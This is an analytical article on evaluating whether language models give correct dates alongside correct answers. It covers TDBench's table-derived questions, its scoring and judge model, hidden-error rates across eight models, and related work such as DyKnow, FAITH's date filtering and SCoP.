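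An empty end date means only that the fact still held when someone last updated the table. Kim and colleagues collected the Wikipedia data on 2 January 2025. A table from that day lists Joe Biden as the current US president, which was out of date 18 days later. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) cites research showing that fixed factual benchmarks go out of date like this and penalise up-to-date models. An evaluator using TDBench still has to update the table and run the queries again, but that is much less work than rewriting the questions.

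### Joining two tables

Some questions refer to an event instead of a date. One asks who was president of the host country for the 7th Winter Olympics. To build it, the program joins a table of Olympic Games to the table of leaders, matching rows that have the same country and overlapping dates:

| Table | Matching row |
|---|---|
| Olympics | 7th Winter Games, Cortina d'Ampezzo, Italy, 26 January to 5 February 1956 |
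| Leaders | Italy, President, Giovanni Gronchi, 11 May 1955 to 11 May 1962 |

As in ERBench, joining the tables chains their rules. The edition of the Games determines the host country, so the edition and role together determine the name at the time of the Games. (The rule about host countries has at least one exception, the 1956 Summer Games, which Melbourne hosted except for the riding events in Stockholm.) A harder version gives only the number of the Games, such as the 24th Summer Olympics, so the model must first identify them as the 1988 Games in Seoul.

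The required dates are less well chosen here. The reference for the Gronchi question is the start and end of his whole term, and GPT-4o supplied both. But a response stating that Italy hosted the Games in early 1956 and that Gronchi was its president at the time would establish the answer and still score zero for its dates, because it gives neither the start nor the end of his term. A response that puts the Cortina Games in 1960 can get full marks for its dates if it gives Gronchi's term correctly. Kim and colleagues measure mistakes in the earlier steps separately, but those mistakes don't lower the time score.

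One of the prompts that Kim and colleagues wrote for the Olympic questions even contains a correct answer with a wrong date. The prompt includes worked examples that show the model how to reason through a timeline. One example correctly identifies Roh Tae-woo as South Korea's president during the 1988 Games but dates his presidency from 1989 to 1993, which would mean he was not yet president when the Games took place. He took office in February 1988.

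### Scoring the dates

Time accuracy (T) for a single question is:

T = (required dates that the response states correctly ÷ all required dates) × 100%

If the question requires one date, T is either 0% or 100%. If it requires two and the model gets one right, T is 50%. Joint accuracy, which Kim and colleagues call AT, gives no half credit.

Another of their questions asks which president of Germany began his term before 30 September 2003 and ended it between that date and 30 June 2007. The answer is Johannes Rau, who served from 1 July 1999 to 30 June 2004. Four invented responses would score as follows:

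| Response | Answer | Time accuracy | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rau, July 1999 to June 2004 | Right | 100% | Pass |
| Rau, July 1999 to June 2005 | Right | 50% | Fail |
| Rau, with no dates | Right | 0% | Fail |
| Horst Köhler, July 1999 to June 2004 | Wrong | 100% | Fail |

The last row shows that time accuracy alone doesn't measure whether an answer is well supported. The dates match the reference, but they aren't Köhler's, since he succeeded Rau in 2004. Only the joint score depends on which dates were given with which answer.

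The second row fails the joint test even though its wrong date doesn't change the conclusion, since a term that ended in June 2005 would still satisfy the question. TDBench requires the dates used in the condition and checks only whether they match the table.

Dates that the condition doesn't mention don't affect the score. For the question about Brazil, a response that says Temer was president from 2014 to 1 January 2019 gets full marks, because only the end date counts and the false start date is an incidental claim.

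### Prompts that call for a date

Unlike ERBench, TDBench specifies which kind of fact models should include. For questions about the present, the prompt calls for the answer followed by "since" and a month and year, which makes it clear that the date should be the start date.

The other questions use a vaguer prompt, which requires the answer and a "rationale with the date information of the fact" and instructs the model to be concise. It doesn't specify whether to give the start date, the end date or both. A model that answers the question about Germany correctly and adds only that Rau left office in June 2004 has followed the instructions reasonably well. Its response still gets half credit on time accuracy and fails the joint test. Since omitted dates count as wrong, the score partly depends on how much a model tends to write. An evaluator could avoid this by asking for both dates every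 time.

Models answer some questions from memory, which is called the "closed-book" setting. In the "open-book" setting, the prompt also includes relevant rows from the table, such as all the presidents of the country in question, along with random ones. The program finds the relevant rows by removing the time condition from the query and running it again. Since the correct date is in the prompt, a model that gives a wrong date in this setting has failed to read or select the right row.

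### The model that checks the dates

Kim and colleagues use a model judge, DeepSeek-R1-14B, to check the dates in each response. A program that looked for the exact string "2019-01-01" would reject "January 1, 2019". It could also confuse a required date with another one in the response, such as the year in "As of 2025, the answer is...". The judge, a fairly small reasoning model, receives the reference dates and the response, and outputs "Yes" if both dates are right, "Half" if one is and "No" if neither is. Its instructions also require each date to have the right meaning, so a start date presented as an end date doesn't count.

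The judge only has to compare dates, but when Kim and colleagues checked 130 of its verdicts by hand, they found that 91.1% were correct. (No whole number out of 130 gives exactly this percentage, so the sample or the scoring must have differed slightly from their description.) In most of the errors, the judge either checked the end date when only the start date mattered or failed to match a date such as "April 1993" with a reference date of 28 April 1993. Both kinds of error tend to fail responses that should pass, which would lower joint accuracy and make the gap look larger.

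In the same test, 95.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts were correct. Kim and colleagues did not use it as the judge because they were also evaluating it and it might favour its own responses. That was a reasonable precaution, though a judge that only compares dates has less room for favouritism than one that rates quality. They could have used GPT-4o to judge the other seven models, or run both judges and reported how much the scores changed.

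They also compared the benchmark's overall verdicts with human ones, using 125 responses for each type of task:

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the present | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Other time conditions, one answer | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Other time conditions, several answers | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Other time conditions, no answer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Joined tables | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Precision is the share of responses the benchmark passed that people also accepted. Recall is the share of responses people accepted that the benchmark also passed. The grading works very well for questions about the present. It is noticeably worse for other questions with a single answer, where people rejected about one in five of the responses that passed. Kim and colleagues explain that the benchmark still has difficulty detecting false statements about things other than dates.

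### When the question is wrong

Good grading can't correct for a question whose wording doesn't match its query. Kim and colleagues compared 130 of the questions GPT-4o wrote with their queries and judged 91.5% accurate, leaving 11 with errors. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

The most common error was changing "prime minister of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister". This changes the meaning slightly, since an officeholder need not have that nationality, but it would rarely change the answer. Replacing "November 1st" with "November" is more serious if two terms began or ended that month. GPT-4o also made mistakes when calculating dates, such as when subtracting two months from a date, but in fewer than 1% of cases.

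GPT-4o both wrote the questions and answered them, so familiar phrasing might have given it an advantage. To test this, Kim and colleagues had four other models write questions from 100 of the same queries. Their questions were very similar to GPT-4o's, averaging 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. This is some reassurance about bias towards GPT-4o but little evidence that the questions are accurate. A question with "before" in place of "after" would share almost all its words with the correct version and might well also score highly.

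Liu and colleagues give an example of a subtler change. Their original question is about someone whose time playing for a team overlapped in a particular way with Alex Ferguson's time as its coach. A model rewrote this as a question about who played for the team "between 1996 and 2013". The new version is more natural but replaces a precise relation between two periods with a loose one. Their system uses a second model to check each rewrite against the original condition, and repairs or discards those that fail. TDBench would benefit from a similar step.

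### When the reference answer is wrong

The reference answer can also be wrong. In one of Kim and colleagues' published examples, the question is which emperor of Japan began his term before 1 October 2019 and ended it after 26 August 2024. The reference answer is Akihito, with a reign from 7 January 1989 to 1 May 2019, which ended more than five years too early. His successor, Naruhito, doesn't fit either because he was still on the throne, so the correct response is "No answer".

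The query couldn't have returned Akihito from a row with that end date. Either the row had a different date when the program ran the query, or something went wrong when Kim and colleagues prepared the example. They kept the example in the revised paper.

If this question is in the benchmark, a model that correctly replies "No answer" gets no credit, but one that names Akihito and dates his reign from January 1989 to May 2019 gets full marks for the answer, the dates and the joint score, even though its explanation shows that he doesn't qualify. The judge can't detect the error because it compares the dates with the reference, not with the condition in the question.

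The end date is also slightly wrong. Akihito abdicated on 30 April 2019, and 1 May was the first day of Naruhito's reign. If the grader compares months, it will mark a model wrong for correctly saying "April 2019".

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that database errors carry over into the questions, and they assume that the data are of reasonable quality. They suggest combining TDBench with existing data-cleaning methods, which would help with the abdication date. The contradiction in the Akihito question is much easier to find, because a program could test every returned date against the question's condition. It would reject this item because 1 May 2019 does not come after 26 August 2024.

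## How often correct answers come with wrong dates, and what that shows

Kim and colleagues ran TDBench on eight models released between 2022 and 2024. On questions about the present from the Wikipedia tables, such as who is king of the Netherlands, the models answered correctly 56.9% of the time on average. They got both the answer and the start date right only 35.2% of the time.

Answer accuracy was 56.9%, but 21.7% of all responses gave a correct answer and failed the date check. The hidden-error share, which is the fraction of correct answers that failed this check, was therefore 38% (21.7 / 56.9).

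| Model | Answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Gap | Hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% | 25.1 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% | 36.5 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% | 7.9 | 12% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7% | 34.1% | 28.6 | 46% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 26.1% | 23.5 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 22.4% | 25.1 | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 29.6% | 14.9 | 33% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9% | 30.9% | 12.0 | 28% |
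| **Average** | **56.9%** | **35.2%** | **21.7** | **38%** |

GPT-4o has the best answer score, but Llama 3.1 leads the joint ranking by eight points. Gemma 2 comes second on answers but fourth on the joint score, because more than half of its correct answers failed the date check. Someone choosing a model by answer accuracy alone would pick GPT-4o, even though Llama 3.1 more often got both the answer and the date right.

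Llama's scores are a little uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives it an answer accuracy of 58.4% and a joint accuracy of 54.2%. Gemma's and Mixtral's figures are the same in both comparisons. Llama leads the joint ranking with either set of numbers.

That comparison also includes TG-LLM, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to reason about time. The training raised answer accuracy from 37% to 41% and joint accuracy from 27% to 34%. The hidden-error share fell from 27% to 17%, so the dates improved more than the answers did.

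### Laws, taxes, heritage and films

The other tables produced very different gaps. These are averages over the same eight models:

| Subject | Answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Gap | Hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on same-sex couples | 83.5% | 40.7% | 42.8 | 51% |
| Carbon taxes | 48.2% | 23.1% | 25.1 | 52% |
| UNESCO heritage | 60.7% | 28.6% | 32.1 | 53% |
| Netflix titles | 28.6% | 22.4% | 6.2 | 22% |

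The gap is much larger for laws than for carbon taxes, but the hidden-error shares are almost the same. The models got more of the law questions right, so there were more correct answers that could have wrong dates.

In the first three subjects, the answer comes from a short list, such as "legal" or "illegal". A model can often guess it, but can't easily guess the month when the law took effect. Granite, the smallest of the open models, had the best answer score on laws (90.1%) and the worst joint score (28.6%). On carbon taxes, it answered 45.1% of the questions correctly but got none of those dates right. Netflix questions ask for a director's name, which is hard to guess, and correct names more often come with the correct year.

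One of the heritage questions is whether UNESCO currently lists Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, as "inscribed" or "proclaimed". The reference is "inscribed", since November 2009, and for this table the date check looks only at the year:

| Model | Answer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Inscribed (right) | November 2009 (right) |
| GPT-3.5 | Inscribed (right) | December 2011 (wrong) |
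| Qwen2 | Inscribed (right) | 2015 (wrong) |
| Granite 3.1 | Inscribed (right) | 2019 (wrong) |
| Gemma 2 | Inscribed (right) | November 2022 (wrong) |
| Mixtral | Proclaimed (wrong) | December 2017 (wrong) |

An answer-only score is the same for the first seven models, although four of them gave a false date. But none of the false dates conflicts with the answer. UNESCO made its proclamations in 2001, 2003 and 2005, so any later year fits "inscribed".

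The published Netflix example is less convincing. The question is who directed the most recent version of *Miracle in Cell No. 7*, and the reference answer is Mehmet Ada Öztekin, with the date October 2019. But Hanung Bramantyo directed an Indonesian remake in 2022, so the reference is right only for the versions listed in the table. Llama answered Lee Hwan-kyung, who directed the Korean original, and gave January 2019. The date check passed this because the year matched, even though that year is unrelated to the director Llama named.

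### Do wrong dates mean wrong reasoning?

In *TDBench*, the slides for their conference talk, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the 21.7-point drop "Right Answer, Wrong Reason" and "reasoning hallucination". They conclude that models hallucinate their reasons about time in roughly 21.7% of cases.

The 21.7% figure is not an accurate rate of false reasons because it leaves out every wrong date given with a wrong answer, as in Mixtral's response about Cheoyongmu. It also includes correct answers given without a date, since the scoring treats a missing date as wrong.

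Most of the failures in these results are probably real mistakes about dates. Missing dates are probably rare, because the prompt for current facts explicitly asks for a date, and all 16 responses in the two published examples contain one. Grading errors can explain few of the failures, since correcting for the precision and recall given earlier would raise the average joint accuracy only from 35.2% to about 36%.

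All of the questions behind the 21.7 points are about the present. As with the Swedish king, the start date is usually an incidental claim, so a wrong one undermines the answer only in unusual cases, such as when the date is in the future.

So the 38% is a decent estimate of how often these models misdated a current fact they otherwise had right. That is a high rate of false statements, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, because naming a king doesn't require reasoning from his coronation date.

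### When the date is part of the question

Questions about the past are a better test of whether the reasons hold up, since most of them, like the one about Michel Temer, make at least one date a required claim. Kim and colleagues ran these with the relevant table rows in the prompt, so the models didn't have to remember anything:

| Model | One answer: answer accuracy | One answer: joint accuracy | One answer: hidden-error share | Several answers: answer accuracy | Several answers: joint accuracy | No answer: answer accuracy |
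|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 15% | 34.4% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.7% | 49.9% | 19% | 60.3% | 49.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 43.7% | 36% | 58.1% | 42.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 52% | 48.6% | 29.4% | 44.2% |
| Mixtral | 49.9% | 36.6% | 27% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 61.9% | 41.7% | 33% | 49.7% | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2 | 63.4% | 57.0% | 10% | 48.3% | 37.7% | 49.1% |
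| Granite 3.1 | 46.9% | 25.8% | 45% | 22.5% | 14.8% | 25.1% |

For questions with one answer, the average hidden-error share is 30%, not far below the 38% for current facts, but the models rank differently. Llama's share is by far the lowest on current facts, at 12%, but the highest on questions with one answer, at 52%. Qwen2's share is 46% on current facts and 10% on questions with one answer, and GPT-3.5's is 53% and 15%.

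Llama's worse results on dates more likely come from the vaguer prompt for these questions, which doesn't tell models to give both dates even when the scoring requires both. Llama is unlikely to have become worse at dates when the prompt contained them. The published results don't separate omitted dates from false ones, so the 30% could include many short but accurate explanations.

Kim and colleagues also asked the questions without the table rows, and all eight models had higher joint accuracy on the single-answer questions than they did with the rows. The average was 52.0% from memory and 40.6% with the correct rows in the prompt. Llama scored 59.4% from memory and 33.2% with the rows. Perhaps the models left out dates that were already in the prompt. The memory figures are also close to the answer accuracies in the table above, so the column could be mislabelled and contain answer accuracy.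 Drawing conclusions from Llama's 52% would be unwise until this is settled.

Several models did badly on questions with no correct answer. For the earlier question about who left office half a year before 20 January 2001, one model answered "Bill Clinton". Kim and colleagues suggest that it matched the date in the question to the same date in the table and ignored "half a year before".

The same habit could partly explain why the results differ by type of time condition. The models did best on "equal" questions, which give both the start and the end of the term, so a model given the table only has to find a row with those two dates. They did worst on "contain" and "overlap" questions, where they have to compare two dates with two others. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that "equal" questions are common in training data, but that seems less relevant when the facts are in the prompt.

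They also found that models handled conditions on the start of a term better than conditions on its end. They suggest that writing from left to right leads models to give more weight to earlier words, but they did not test this. If the program also contains the faulty condition printed for "finished-by", the benchmark itself could explain some of the low scores on that relation.

Without the table, the models' accuracy also varied by period. For questions about countries, it rose gradually across the periods from 1985 to 2010. For all questions about countries, athletes and organisations combined, it peaked for 2010 to 2015 and fell for 2020 to 2025, probably because the training data contained less about recent years.

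### A prompt with the wrong date in it

The prompt that misdates Roh Tae-woo's presidency gives a right answer with a bad reason, and people probably wrote it. Kim and colleagues used two sets of worked examples for the Olympic questions. One uses an ordinary chain of thought, and the other, called Time-CoT, also lists who held the post and when. Both include the question about South Korea's president during the 1988 Games.

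The Time-CoT example goes through these steps:

1. The Games took place in South Korea in September 1988.
2. Roh Tae-woo was president from 1989 to 1993, and Kim Young-sam from 1993 to 1998.
3. The year in question is 1988.
4. So the answer is Roh Tae-woo.

The answer is correct, but it doesn't follow from the dates in step 2. If those dates were right, Roh took office after the Games, and the president in 1988 must have been someone who isn't on the list. Whoever wrote the example presumably already knew the answer and didn't notice that the dates ruled it out.

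The ordinary example states only that the president of South Korea in September 1988 was Roh Tae-woo. This is true and it is enough to answer the question. TDBench's scoring treats the two very differently from how a careful reader would:

| | Ordinary example | Time-CoT example |
|---|---|---|
| Are the stated dates true? | Yes | The start date is false |
| Do they support the answer? | Yes | No, they contradict it |
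| Time accuracy | 0% | 50% |
| Joint result | Fail | Fail |

The ordinary example gets 0% because it gives neither the start nor the end of Roh's term. If the judge accepts a year without a month, the Time-CoT example gets half credit for "1993", so its self-contradictory explanation scores higher than the ordinary one, which works.

The reported effects of these prompts are large. GPT-4 rose from 67.2% to 92.4% with the ordinary examples and to 93.9% with Time-CoT. GPT-3.5 fell from 63.1% to 39.4% and 15.2%, respectively. But these figures may not all measure the same thing. The scores without examples are identical to the joint accuracies elsewhere in the paper. The ordinary examples, however, contain no term dates, so a model that copied their format would have a joint accuracy of zero, yet most models scored above 70%. If the scores with examples are answer accuracies, GPT-4 improved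 from 88.4% to 92.4%, which is 4 points rather than 25.

Time-CoT seems to have made GPT-3.5 too quick to reply "No answer" to ordinary questions about the past. The model correctly gave that reply to 97.1% of the questions that had no answer, up from 56.8%, but its joint accuracy fell from 38.7% to 12.7% on questions with one answer and was 0.4% on questions with several.

Kim and colleagues also tried giving the models passages retrieved from Wikipedia. This helped some models but cut GPT-4's score on the Olympic questions from 67.2% to 35.4%. For the question about the 7th Winter Games, held in 1956, the search returned an article about the 1964 Games. On the questions about the past, the search found a passage containing the answer for 67% of the "after" questions but only 20% of the "before" questions and 14% of the "overlap" ones. Systems that filter evidence by date aim to prevent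 such mismatches.

### Figures that conflict with the definitions

Two of the paper's other tables contain numbers that are hard or impossible to reconcile with its definitions.

The first covers synthetic medical records, with questions such as which doctor treated a certain patient during a certain period. On questions with several answers, four of the eight models have a joint accuracy above their time accuracy:

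| Model | Answer accuracy | Time accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 94.8% | 52.1% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.8% | 68.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.5% | 50.4% | 61.9% |
| Mixtral | 97.1% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

Any response that passes the joint test has a time accuracy of 100%. If 78.3% of Gemma's responses passed, its average time accuracy must be at least 78.3%, but the table gives 52.1%. When there are several answers, there are several ways to average the dates, so the two columns may use different methods. The paper's definitions don't cover this.

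The results on single-answer medical questions are possible but odd. Average time accuracy was 91.9%, while answer accuracy was only 42.7%, so in about half of the responses the models gave the right dates with the wrong doctor or medication. Almost every correct answer also had correct dates; the hidden-error share was about 3%. One would hope for a share this low when the dates are in the prompt, and it makes the 30% for the Wikipedia questions look even stranger.

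Kim and colleagues suggest that models do better on the medical questions because they have not memorized facts about these patients that could interfere with their answers. This explanation fits the high scores on questions with several answers or none, but not the results on single-answer questions, where average answer accuracy was 15 points lower than on Wikipedia data.

The second table covers the Olympic questions. For each step, it gives the share of responses that got that step wrong after getting the previous step right. Take Llama's results on two-step questions, in which a model has to work out the host country and date and then name the office-holder:

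- Llama's final answer was right 91.9% of the time.
- After a correct first step, it got the second step wrong 68.8% of the time.
- So at most 31.2% of all responses can have had both steps right.
- At least 60.7% of all responses must then have named the right leader without getting the host country and date right.

It is very hard to believe that Llama usually named the right president of the wrong country. GPT-4o's results on three-step questions have a milder form of the same problem. Its final answer was right 90.4% of the time, but its error rate at the second step implies that at most 73.7% of its responses were right throughout. This may be because the program counts a step as wrong when a concise response leaves it out. If so, the error rates partly measure brevity and can't support the paper's conclusions about which step is hardest for each model.

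On average, 80.8% of answers to the two-step questions were correct, and 70.0% of responses had both the correct answer and the correct dates, so 13% of the correct answers came with wrong dates (the hidden-error share). For three-step questions, the figures were 56.4% and 52.3%, and the hidden-error share was 7%. The three-step questions had fewer correct answers, but a larger share of those came with correct dates, perhaps because a lucky guess is less likely when a model has to get through three steps.

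### Adding a date check to another benchmark

Kim and colleagues also added their date check to DyKnow, a 2024 benchmark by Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi. DyKnow has models complete sentences about current facts, then sorts the responses into correct, outdated and incorrect. Kim and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for a start date too. Five graduate students then graded 1,000 responses, with at least two students grading each one.

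Adding the date check to DyKnow's original grading raised its agreement with the students, measured by F1, from 0.77 to 0.96 for correct responses, from 0.73 to 0.91 for outdated ones, and from 0.39 to 0.64 for incorrect ones.

Much of the improvement from checking dates comes from how the students graded, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that date checks make grading more accurate. The students appear to have counted a response as correct only if both the answer and the date were right. However well a method grades answers, if it ignores dates it will disagree with those labels whenever a right answer has a wrong date. If the students had graded only the answers, adding a date check would have lowered agreement, because the check would reject those responses.

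The result shows that a program can apply the joint standard almost as people do. The students agreed with 98% of the passes when the program checked dates, but only 67% when it didn't. The other 33% is a rough second estimate of the hidden-error share for current facts. It is close to TDBench's 38%, though it also includes some mistakes in grading the answers themselves.

### How far off is the date?

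TDBench scores a date that is one month off the same as one that is fifty years off. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, argue that this kind of grading discards useful information. They collected 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or lengths of time. In their opening example, one model answers 5 hours instead of 3 on one question. The other model, asked when to stop taking a drug before an anaesthetic, answers 24 hours instead of 8. Each model gets one of the two questions right, so they tie on exact match, but the second model's mistake is much larger.

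They tried two measures from forecasting. The first, sMAPE, expresses each error as a percentage:

error = |stated value − true value| ÷ (|stated value| + |true value|) × 100%

Measuring errors as percentages works for lengths of time. An age of 28 instead of 27 is an error of 1.8%. It makes little sense for calendar years, because the percentage depends on when the calendar begins. Answering 1989 instead of 1988 is an error of 0.03%. Abbood and colleagues don't use this measure for full dates.

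The second measure, MASE, divides the error by how much the correct answers to similar questions typically vary. One model dated the racing driver Jenson Button's first championship to 2018 instead of 2009. This nine-year error was about five times the typical variation, for a scaled error of 5.12.

The ranking of the six open models that Abbood and colleagues tested depended on the measure. Llama 3.3 70B came first on exact match, and Qwen2.5 14B came first on sMAPE. Llama 3.1 8B was last on exact match but second on MASE. Abbood and colleagues suspect that developers other than Meta made their models worse at estimating plausible dates by training them on synthetic data, but a comparison of two Llama models with four others is weak evidence for this. MASE has no upper limit, so a few absurd answers can dominate the average. On one dataset, answers that were too high had a mean scaled error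 of 48 with a standard deviation of 335.

Models are often off by exactly one, which is probably the most useful finding for date checks. These near misses made up 49.5% of all errors on questions about Wikipedia tables and 11.6% on a synthetic test. Many come from real ambiguity. For example, someone born in 1946 could be 26 or 27 in 1973, depending on the month. Strict grading counts near misses together with serious mistakes, so some of TDBench's failed dates may also be small errors, but its published results don't include the sizes of the errors.

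Distance alone isn't enough either, because a small error can ruin an explanation and a large one can be harmless:

| Statement | Error | Does the stated date fit the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheoyongmu inscribed since 2022 | 13 years | Yes |
| Cheoyongmu inscribed since 2011 | 2 years | Yes |
| Roh Tae-woo president from 1989, so during the 1988 Games | 1 year | No |

A better grader would report both how far off the date is and whether it fits the question. A program could check the fit by testing the dates in a response against the time condition in TDBench's query, just as it could test the reference dates. The invented response that ends Johannes Rau's term in June 2005 would count as wrong about the date but consistent with the answer, while the Roh example would count as wrong on both.

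### Changing the date in the question

Changing the year in a question is another way to test whether a model knows when something was true. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mistral 7B model that correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. The 1992 question alone would not have revealed that the model was ignoring the year.

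Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, answered questions from memory. In the test closest to TDBench's date check, each model was first asked a question such as which award Yoichiro Nambu received in 2008, and then the reverse, when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the example used to illustrate the test, the model answers the first question correctly and then replies that he never received the prize.

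GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, and 16.5% correctly in both the original and reversed forms. In the terms used for explanations, the gap is 14.9 points and the hidden-error share is 47%. For the other models, the share was between 55% and 68%. These shares are larger than most of those in TDBench's results for current facts, even though both tests ask for a fact and its date. The grader may be one reason. In another test, Wallat and colleagues noticed that their model-based grader handled differently worded dates poorly, and they wrote a date-matching program for that test. They still used the model-based grader for the reversed questions, whose answers are all dates.

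Three of their other tests altered the year in 3,000 questions based on news archives:

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative date | "69 years ago" instead of "in 1954" | Models lost 28% to 50% of their correct answers |
| No date | "What prize did Hemingway win?" | Models lost 40% to 49% of their correct answers |
| Wrong date | "in 1953" instead of "in 1954" | GPT-4 gave the original answer 13.3% of the time instead of 43.1% |

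The second result is the most informative about correct answers. More than half of them stayed correct when the question contained no year. Either those questions didn't need a year or the model could guess the usual answer, so getting them right doesn't show that it knew when the events happened. A benchmark could remove such questions before scoring dates.

The wrong-date test is harder to interpret because it has no single correct response. If someone held an office in both 1953 and 1954, swapping those years should not change the answer. If the question is about a prize from 1954, the model should point out the wrong date. A model that changes its answer is at least using the year. For five of the six models, the results for a ten-year shift are identical to those for a one-year shift, to the decimal, which suggests an error in the table.

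The models were also much less accurate when they had to give more precise dates. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of historical events and the exact day for 56.3%. Llama 3.1 8B got the year right for 52.8%, the month for 17.9% and the day for 13.0%. Accepting the right year alone would probably close part of TDBench's gap on the Wikipedia questions, where the prompt also asks for a month.

Like separate sub-questions, these tests don't grade the original explanation, and they require several questions where TDBench requires one. But changing the year shows whether the answer depends on it, and some of the tests work without a reference answer. Wallat and colleagues used the agreement between each model's answers to the original and altered questions to predict whether the original answer was right. For Llama 3.1, these predictions were 14.9% better than always guessing the more common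 outcome.

### Newer models

All the models in these studies are now old. No one appears to have published results for TDBench's date check, or a close equivalent, on the leading models of 2026.

Current frontier models may show smaller gaps. In the study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always gave the right age for public figures it recognised, which requires an approximate birth date. A current frontier model would probably make few mistakes about when a well-known head of state took office. Its performance is much less certain on the start dates of carbon taxes or heritage listings, where even models that answered correctly usually got the date wrong.

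A new run of the test should count missing dates, harmless errors and dates that contradict the answer separately.

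## Checking that the evidence fits the time the question asks about

When a system looks up facts, a grader can check the evidence as well as the dates in the explanation. A passage can be accurate and on the right subject but describe the wrong year. For example, a search for a question about the 1956 Winter Olympics returned an article on the 1964 Games. Some systems now discard such passages before answering, and some benchmarks score whether the evidence belongs to the right period.

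### From an event to a pair of dates

*Faithful Temporal Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources* (Jia, Christmann and Weikum, 2024) describes FAITH, a system that filters its evidence by date. The filtering is meant to prevent answers that are correct but don't depend on the date in the question. A system can correctly name Freddie Mercury as Queen's lead singer in 1975 just because he is the band's most famous member, but many systems would also name him for 2000, nine years after his death.

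Filtering is harder when the question mentions an event instead of a date, such as "during the 1988 Olympics". One of Jia and colleagues' examples asks for Queen's record company when the band recorded "Bohemian Rhapsody". FAITH handles it like this:

1. A small language model extracts the entity (Queen), the relation (record company), the type of answer and the time relation (overlap).
2. Because there is no date, another small model writes two more questions, asking when the recording started and when it ended.
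3. FAITH answers both by running the whole procedure on them, which gives August and September 1975.
4. It collects facts about Queen from Wikidata and from Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes, and turns each fact into a sentence.
5. It discards every sentence without a date that overlaps with August to September 1975.
6. A neural network picks the answer from the 100 most relevant sentences left, along with the sentences that support it.

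The answer is EMI. For 1990, it would be Parlophone.

In *A Demonstration System for Faithful Temporal Question Answering*, Jia, Hou and Jin (2026) use the example of a question about an award that the jazz singer Sarah Vaughan received at the time of her Grammy Lifetime Achievement Award. FAITH dated the Grammy to 1989, and the filter cut the evidence from 4,047 pieces to 623.

The filter matches dates, but it doesn't check what they refer to. A sentence that mentions a record company and, separately, a tour in September 1975 could pass it.

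### What the date filter gains and loses

Jia and colleagues tested FAITH with and without the filter on two sets of questions. They built TIQ from questions that mention events instead of dates, which are much rarer in TimeQuestions, an older set. They also read the evidence for 100 correct answers from each set:

| | TIQ | TimeQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy with the filter | 49.1% | 53.5% |
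| Answer accuracy without the filter | 45.9% | 57.1% |
| Correct answers whose evidence ignored or broke the time condition, with the filter | 0% | 1% |
| The same, without the filter | 8% | 13% |

The 8% and 13% are hidden-error shares for evidence. In these failures, the evidence can be true without fully supporting the answer. When asked which 2011 film starred Taylor Lautner, both versions correctly answered *Abduction*. With the filter, the evidence was a table row that included the year. Without it, the evidence showed only that Lautner was in the cast, so nothing connected the film to 2011.

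The real shares for the unfiltered version are probably higher, because Jia and colleagues sampled only questions that both versions answered correctly. Their other results imply that the filtered version got 29% of the questions that the unfiltered version answered correctly on TIQ wrong, and 21% of those on TimeQuestions. For some of these questions, there was presumably no suitably dated evidence to find.

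They also replaced the dates in 500 questions with random ones, such as 12 October 6267. FAITH gave no answer to 467 of them. It failed on some of the others because it treated a four-digit number, such as the official number of a Swiss village, as a year. A date in the year 6267 is easy to reject, though. Moving the original date by a year or two would be a harder test and closer to the mistakes people make.

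The filter also removed the correct answer in 22% of FAITH's failures on TIQ and 26% on TimeQuestions, or roughly one in nine of all questions. This helps explain why answer accuracy on TimeQuestions is higher without the filter. Someone who looked only at accuracy would turn the filter off, but more of the correct answers would then lack evidence for the date.

### Running the time condition as a program

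Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCoP*, apply the same idea to temporal knowledge graphs, in which every fact has a date or a period. Their example question asks who was the last person to negotiate with Ali Jafari before the Italian media did. A language model splits it into a known event (the Italian media negotiated with Jafari) and a pattern with a gap (someone negotiated with Jafari). It then translates "before" into a filter and "last" into a sorting rule, and a program applies them to the graph:

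| Who negotiated with Jafari | Date | Before the Italian media? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Brown | 5 March 2015 | No | No |
| Italian media | 1 March 2015 | Known event | Only for reference |
| Eric Carter | 28 February 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Samira Haddad | 26 February 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Hill | 20 February 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Stone | 30 January 2015 | Yes | No |

For "last", the program keeps the three latest facts in case of ties, so a language model still has to pick the answer, Eric Carter, from those three. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, a model that relies on ordinary similarity search answers Samira Haddad instead.

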